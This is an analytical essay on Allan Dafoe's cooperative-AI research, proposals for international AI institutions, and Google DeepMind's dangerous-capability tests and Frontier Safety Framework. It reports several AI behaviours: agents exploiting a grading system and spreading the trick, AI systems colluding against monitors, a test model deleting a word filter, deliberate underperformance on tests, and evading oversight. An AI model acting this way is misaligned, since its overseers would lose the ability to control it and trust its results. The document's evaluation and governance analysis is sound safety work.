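The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage over mediators who were members of the public, not professionals. Groups also tended to be less divided after the discussion. Participants had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement. The study is good evidence that AI can help with understanding and communication, but it didn't test commitment.

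In a more recent experiment, DeepMind had 100 Gemini agents work together on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat, according to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. One agent found a way to exploit the grading system, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. Sharing the trick and reporting it were both cooperative acts, but the first worked against the people running the experiment and the second helped them. Results like this matter more if Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, are right that AGI may arrive as a society of agents rather than one powerful mind.

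### The case against more cooperative AI

Cooperation benefits its participants but may harm others. Dafoe and colleagues gave many examples, including criminals who use reputation systems on the dark web and bidders who collude in an auction. They also noted that companies' pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without communicating. Many of the skills used in cooperation are also useful for coercion, since understanding what someone fears can help you reassure or threaten them.

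They replied with the hypothesis that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm, and gave three arguments for it. First, cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, but gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones over the long run of biological and human history.

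The argument about coercion is the weakest. It relies on the observation that the world has not suffered more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived, because leaders who have them became more careful with each other. But Dafoe also thinks the Cold War's expected harm may have exceeded that of the world wars. If so, the two sides' threats did not offset each other, and the world avoided greater destruction by luck.

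The hypothesis also assumes that everyone gains the skill. Dafoe recognises that AI systems might come to cooperate far better with each other than with people, and leave humans behind as trading partners and decision makers. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) compares humans in that position to cats. Cats have trained people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people also cooperate with each other to have cats spayed, without the cats having any say.

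A related worry is that AI systems could collude against human oversight. Many safety plans use some AI systems to monitor others, and these plans fail if the systems collude. Dafoe accepts that this is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of his programme. He answers that researchers should investigate collusion first and judge each part of the programme separately, and that global coordination matters enough to justify the risk. This is a judgement about priorities and does not make collusion less likely. But judging the parts separately is a good suggestion, because a tool that helps citizens find common ground seems to carry much less of this risk than training AI systems to trust one another.

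Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AGI, has explored designing an AI that would avoid modelling minds in much detail, partly to make it worse at manipulating its programmers. Such an AI would presumably also negotiate poorly, so this approach is hard to combine with Dafoe's aim of building AI that is good at cooperating.

Wiblin raised a different doubt, that AI systems will learn to cooperate anyway. His reasoning was that companies will fix agents that cannot deal with other agents, because such agents are bad at their jobs, and that a very intelligent system could work out for itself how to avoid conflict. Dafoe calls the extreme version of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", in which AGI is so good at cooperating that it solves the world's coordination problems as a by-product. Anyone who believes this can concentrate on alignment and leave coordination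 problems to AGI.

Dafoe gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems will cooperate easily. People can read each other fairly well because they share a biology and want broadly similar things. AI systems might have much stranger goals, and might even be willing to stake everything on a coin toss. A system that let a rival inspect its inner workings would give away bargaining secrets, and a backdoor could make the inspection worthless. Dafoe accepts that some cooperative skill will come without special effort, but he bets that early research will bring it sooner, relative to how powerful the systems are.

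Dafoe's own advice to safety researchers is to work on what customers won't pay for soon enough. By that standard, much of cooperative AI looks like a poor choice, since businesses will pay for agents that understand and communicate well. Work on commitment and institutions fits the advice better, because each customer wants an agent that gets them a good deal, and few have a reason to pay for a system that every side can trust.

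### Four institutions for states

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments could set up. Dafoe was one of its eleven authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and researchers working with OpenAI. The paper is unusually frank about the weaknesses of the four bodies and does not argue that they are the best options.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the technology's benefits and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Ho and colleagues doubted there was enough science to summarise. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and the subject changed quickly. They also feared governments would politicise the work. Even so, this proposal has come closest to being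 realised. Bengio leads an international scientific report on AI safety, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. Setting standards is slow, and a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later. It is also unclear why states would join, since some would fear that others would cheat secretly and some that inspectors would expose their secrets. Ho and colleagues suggested making membership a condition of access to AI technology or computing power. Members could also refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, as states already close their airspace to flights from countries that do not meet international aviation standards.

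Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developed the idea of using computing power as the incentive. Under his plan, only countries that met the standards of an international AI agency could import the most advanced chips. He argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear materials, because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods he considered has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield says his case would be much weaker if developers came to need far less computing power, and the falling training costs that worry Dafoe suggest that this may be happening.

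Belfield hoped such an agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which in September 2024 covered ten countries and the European Union. The institutes have made testing much more common, but no international body has the power to inspect or punish a frontier developer.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that could not otherwise get it. Its models include Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, and the Atomic Development Authority, an international owner of nuclear technology that the United States proposed after the Second World War but that was never created. A neutral coalition with strong AI might also make states less afraid of falling behind, which could ease the race between them. Ho and colleagues cautioned that poor countries often lack the infrastructure and training to use AI, and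 that sharing powerful general-purpose systems could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. No such body exists, though developers who publish their model weights have provided some of this access, without control over who uses the models or how.

An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and give them a lot of computing power and access to the best models. Companies might not share their most valuable models with outsiders, who could leak or copy them. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the company laboratories where they are most useful, a concern close to Dafoe's own reason for joining DeepMind. National institutes now do some of this work with models that companies lend them, but no joint laboratory exists on that scale.

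The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal overlaps most with the Governance Organization's work on standards, but so far it is a plan for an agreement, not an organisation. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes any agreement more valuable but harder to reach. Ho and colleagues had suggested that a smaller group of frontier states might need to deal with urgent risks first. Much will depend on who carries out the independent checks, because governments will be more willing to restrain their own companies if they can verify that others are doing the same.

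## Testing and managing extreme risks at Google DeepMind

Google still does most of the checking of its models itself, and Dafoe helped to design that process. In late 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that his team worked in three areas. Frontier safety involves testing models for dangerous abilities, forecasting when those abilities will arrive and planning for them. Frontier governance involves advising on norms, policies, regulations and institutions. Frontier planning involves trying to foresee what will matter on the way to AGI.

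That was a lot of work for a small team, and the team relied on others. DeepMind has separate teams for alignment, Gemini's safety, responsibility and policy, and Google has its own policy staff. Dafoe's team also helped set up a fund for safety research alongside the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models.

### From a proposal to a set of tests

The team's method goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Dafoe was listed last among its 21 authors, who included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and GovAI. The paper defines extreme risks as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or a comparable political upheaval.

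"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers test both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its aims were bad. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need very strong safeguards and strong evidence of good behaviour.

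Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and recognizing whether a model is being tested or used. They wanted companies to start testing before a large training run, on smaller models that might give early warning, and to continue during the run. If the results were bad enough, they thought the company should delay or pause the run. They also advised companies not to promise customers or investors a release date, so that the companies would remain free to stop. The paper did not cover structural risks.

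DeepMind put the proposal into practice in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a paper in which Dafoe was heavily involved. It tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception, cyber ability, self-proliferation (the skills a model would need to start new copies of itself) and self-reasoning (how well it understands its own situation). DeepMind handled biological threats separately.

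One of the self-reasoning tests asks a model about two historical events, one from before its training data ends and one from after, and allows it a single search. Suppose the data ends in December 2023, and the questions are who won an election in 2019 and who won another in 2024. The model can answer the first from memory, so it should search for the second. To do so, it has to know roughly when its data ends and work out, without being told, that the 2024 election came later.

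A model that chose at random would search for the right event half the time, so one success means little. Ten successes in a row would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts. In some versions, the testers also tell the model when its training data ends or when the events happened. A model that succeeds only when told when its training data ends can compare dates but doesn't know enough about itself.

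Searching for the right election is harmless. Another test comes closer to the behaviour that worries safety researchers, because it checks whether a model will notice a restriction and remove it to finish its task. The model has to write an email, but a filter blanks out some of the words it needs. If it looks through its files, which are a mock-up of a real system, it can find the list of banned words and delete them.

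Gemini 1.0 scored poorly on self-reasoning, between 1 and 2 out of 5. It scored about the same on cyber ability, 2 on self-proliferation and 3 on persuasion. Dafoe called the five-point scale "very subjective", although the results behind it were more quantitative. The scores are now only of historical interest.

### What a low score can show

These tests are meant to find the most a model can do. If even its best performance is too weak to cause extreme harm, the developer can conclude that the model is safe in that respect. This conclusion does not hold if the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance, which Dafoe says often takes months of experiment.

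Gemini 1.0 did poorly on hacking tests, which surprised Wiblin because models are good at programming. Dafoe explained this partly by citing a Google project called Naptime, whose researchers found that language models did much better on cyber tasks with the right tools, an interactive environment and room to reason. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers did not give the model the right support, which an attacker with more time might provide.

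A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. Better tools would not solve this problem, because the model would be hiding its ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility, along with the model's awareness of being tested, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Dafoe offered two remedies for unreliable tests. The first is to watch how a model is used outside the laboratory, for instance whether security companies choose to spend their own time and money on it. This is more realistic than a test, but a model may have had an ability for months before anyone sees its effects. The second is to release models in stages, first to staff, then to a growing number of trusted testers and finally to the public, while keeping the weights private. Staged release limits the damage from an ability the tests missed,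 if the first users to discover it report it.

For the 2024 paper, DeepMind also asked professional forecasters at the Swift Centre to predict when models would reach certain scores on its tests. Dafoe found their forecasts reasonable and wanted future papers to include similar ones. He also loosely predicted that cyber abilities might become "quite significant" in 6, 12 or 18 months, which meant between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

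Dafoe was about right. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber ability, which is set below the level Google considers critical, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of technology companies' documents. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google added safeguards to Gemini 3.6 Flash against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

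By October Google was advertising the ability, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model of that name as state of the art in cybersecurity. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google gave the model first to people who defend computer systems. Holding back its best model loses Google customers, so doing it is stronger evidence than a test score that Google takes the danger seriously. Giving defenders the model first is also a step towards Dafoe's "win condition", in which defenders have the newest models.

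### How the framework turns results into decisions

A test only helps if the developer acts on the result. Google's rules for doing so are in its Frontier Safety Framework, announced in May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Version 3.1 contains the current process (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework begins with the ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, staff identify the minimum capabilities a model would need, and these become a critical capability level. There are critical levels for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that speed up or automate AI research.

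To assess the risk of cyberattacks, staff look at what attacks cost. Google DeepMind explained in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that it had studied real high-impact attacks and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step. A model with an impressive ability may add little danger if the expensive steps stay expensive. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $600,000 to find a flaw and $50,000 to write deceptive emails. A model that makes finding the flaw 90% cheaper lowers the total to $460,000, while one that makes writing the emails 90% cheaper lowers it only to $955,000.

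Google runs early-warning tests before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again if a later version is much more capable. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power a real user might give it. The alert threshold is lower than the critical level, so a model should set off the alert before it becomes dangerous.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. This usually means protecting the weights against theft and making the model harder to misuse, such as by monitoring its use, verifying users and blocking tricks that get around its safeguards. If staff think the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if they had set it too low, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they had.

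Finally, if a model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" agrees. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, Google applies the same process to high-risk internal uses, because these could do harm even if the model is never released.

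Google's decision-makers may take other companies' models into account. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's release adds less danger, so Google may accept more risk from it. This reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them. Dafoe has spent years describing this kind of competitive pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, gives the same warning about several companies' frameworks.

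### Four versions in two years

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) names Dafoe among seven people who led the work. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) again lists him among the leaders. Flynn, King and Dragan's announcement of the third version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), does not mention him, and version 3.1 credits no individuals. He may have contributed to both versions, but there is no public evidence that he did.

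| Version | Main changes | Dafoe's named role |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | Co-wrote the announcement; one of seven leaders |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Recommended security for each critical level; safety cases for misuse; a first approach to models that deliberately undermine human control | One of nine leaders |
| 3.0, September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation; safety cases for large internal uses of models that speed up AI research | None |
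| 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe; stronger security against insiders and criminal groups; a short section on governance | None |

Version 3.1 was the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. It introduced the tracked levels that the October report on Gemini 4 Argon uses.

One of those levels concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can use details of its surroundings and get around basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. The single-search test was an early and much easier measure of one part of this. Google must now regularly assess the danger from any model at this level, including from use by its own staff.

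The framework now covers more dangers, but some of its promises have become less definite. In 2024 Google aimed to test its models every time their effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. The original critical level for AI research gave the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, while the current one refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also said in 2024 that if a model reached the alert stage before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take extra precautions. Version 3.1 omits that statement. It still makes release conditional on an acceptable risk, but gives Google more freedom to decide what is acceptable.

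### Google as its own judge

Wiblin put the obvious objection to Dafoe that a company has an enormous conflict of interest when it judges whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Version 3.1 of the framework does little to answer this. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security but found the governance section thin. Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. It says it may involve outside experts, but not when or what they would be allowed to see.

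Stelling and colleagues had already found this to be the weakest part of Google's framework. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, using aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries as their standard. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, slightly above the median of 18% but well below Anthropic's 34%. For governance it scored only 12%, against a median of 20%.

The overall score is not as bad as it looks. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would still score only 54%, and Google was the only company to cover all four areas of risk that the reviewers suggested. The reviewers also judged what companies had promised in their frameworks, not what they did. Google's governance score is harder to excuse, because copying the best competitor on each governance criterion would earn 75%. Google could improve it without waiting for any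 scientific advance, but would have to say publicly who decides and give someone independent the job of checking. The 2026 governance section, which came after this assessment, does neither.

Google has also fallen short of its safety promises at least once. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without the usual safety report. Critics said this broke commitments that Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google had labelled the release experimental, and it published a model card later that month. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, during which outsiders could not check Google's safety claims.

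A few months earlier, Dafoe had cited the White House commitments as evidence that Google was sincere. After Google signed them, he said, staff identified every promise, spelled out what it meant and made sure that someone was working on it. He said the Frontier Safety Framework was not "cheap talk" either, and called it a kind of proto-regulation that could later constrain the whole industry. Google's staff may well have done the work he describes, but the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was still late.

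Dafoe does not defend permanent self-regulation. He told Wiblin that governance should have several layers, including government rules and independent testing, and that it would be bad for companies and society if each company kept its own framework. He saw the early frameworks as a first guess that others should improve until the industry had a common standard.

The framework depends on such a standard. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, it recommends exceptionally strong security, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. This is reasonable, because securing one company's weights achieves little if thieves can steal an equally powerful model from another. But this conditional promise, unlike the one in the prisoner's dilemma, is not binding. Google's rivals can't inspect its security, and Google can rewrite the framework whenever it likes.

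The law has begun to make such promises more binding. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is tiny for Google, and the law may encourage vague frameworks, because a promise to do what the company considers appropriate is hard to violate. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

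Google's own attitude to binding rules has been mixed. In March 2025 it asked the US government to support a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. That July it agreed to sign the European code, though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Signing was a concession that Meta refused to make. But the Act was already law, and Wiblin had asked for a company to go further and publicly support a specific, burdensome restriction before anyone forces it to.
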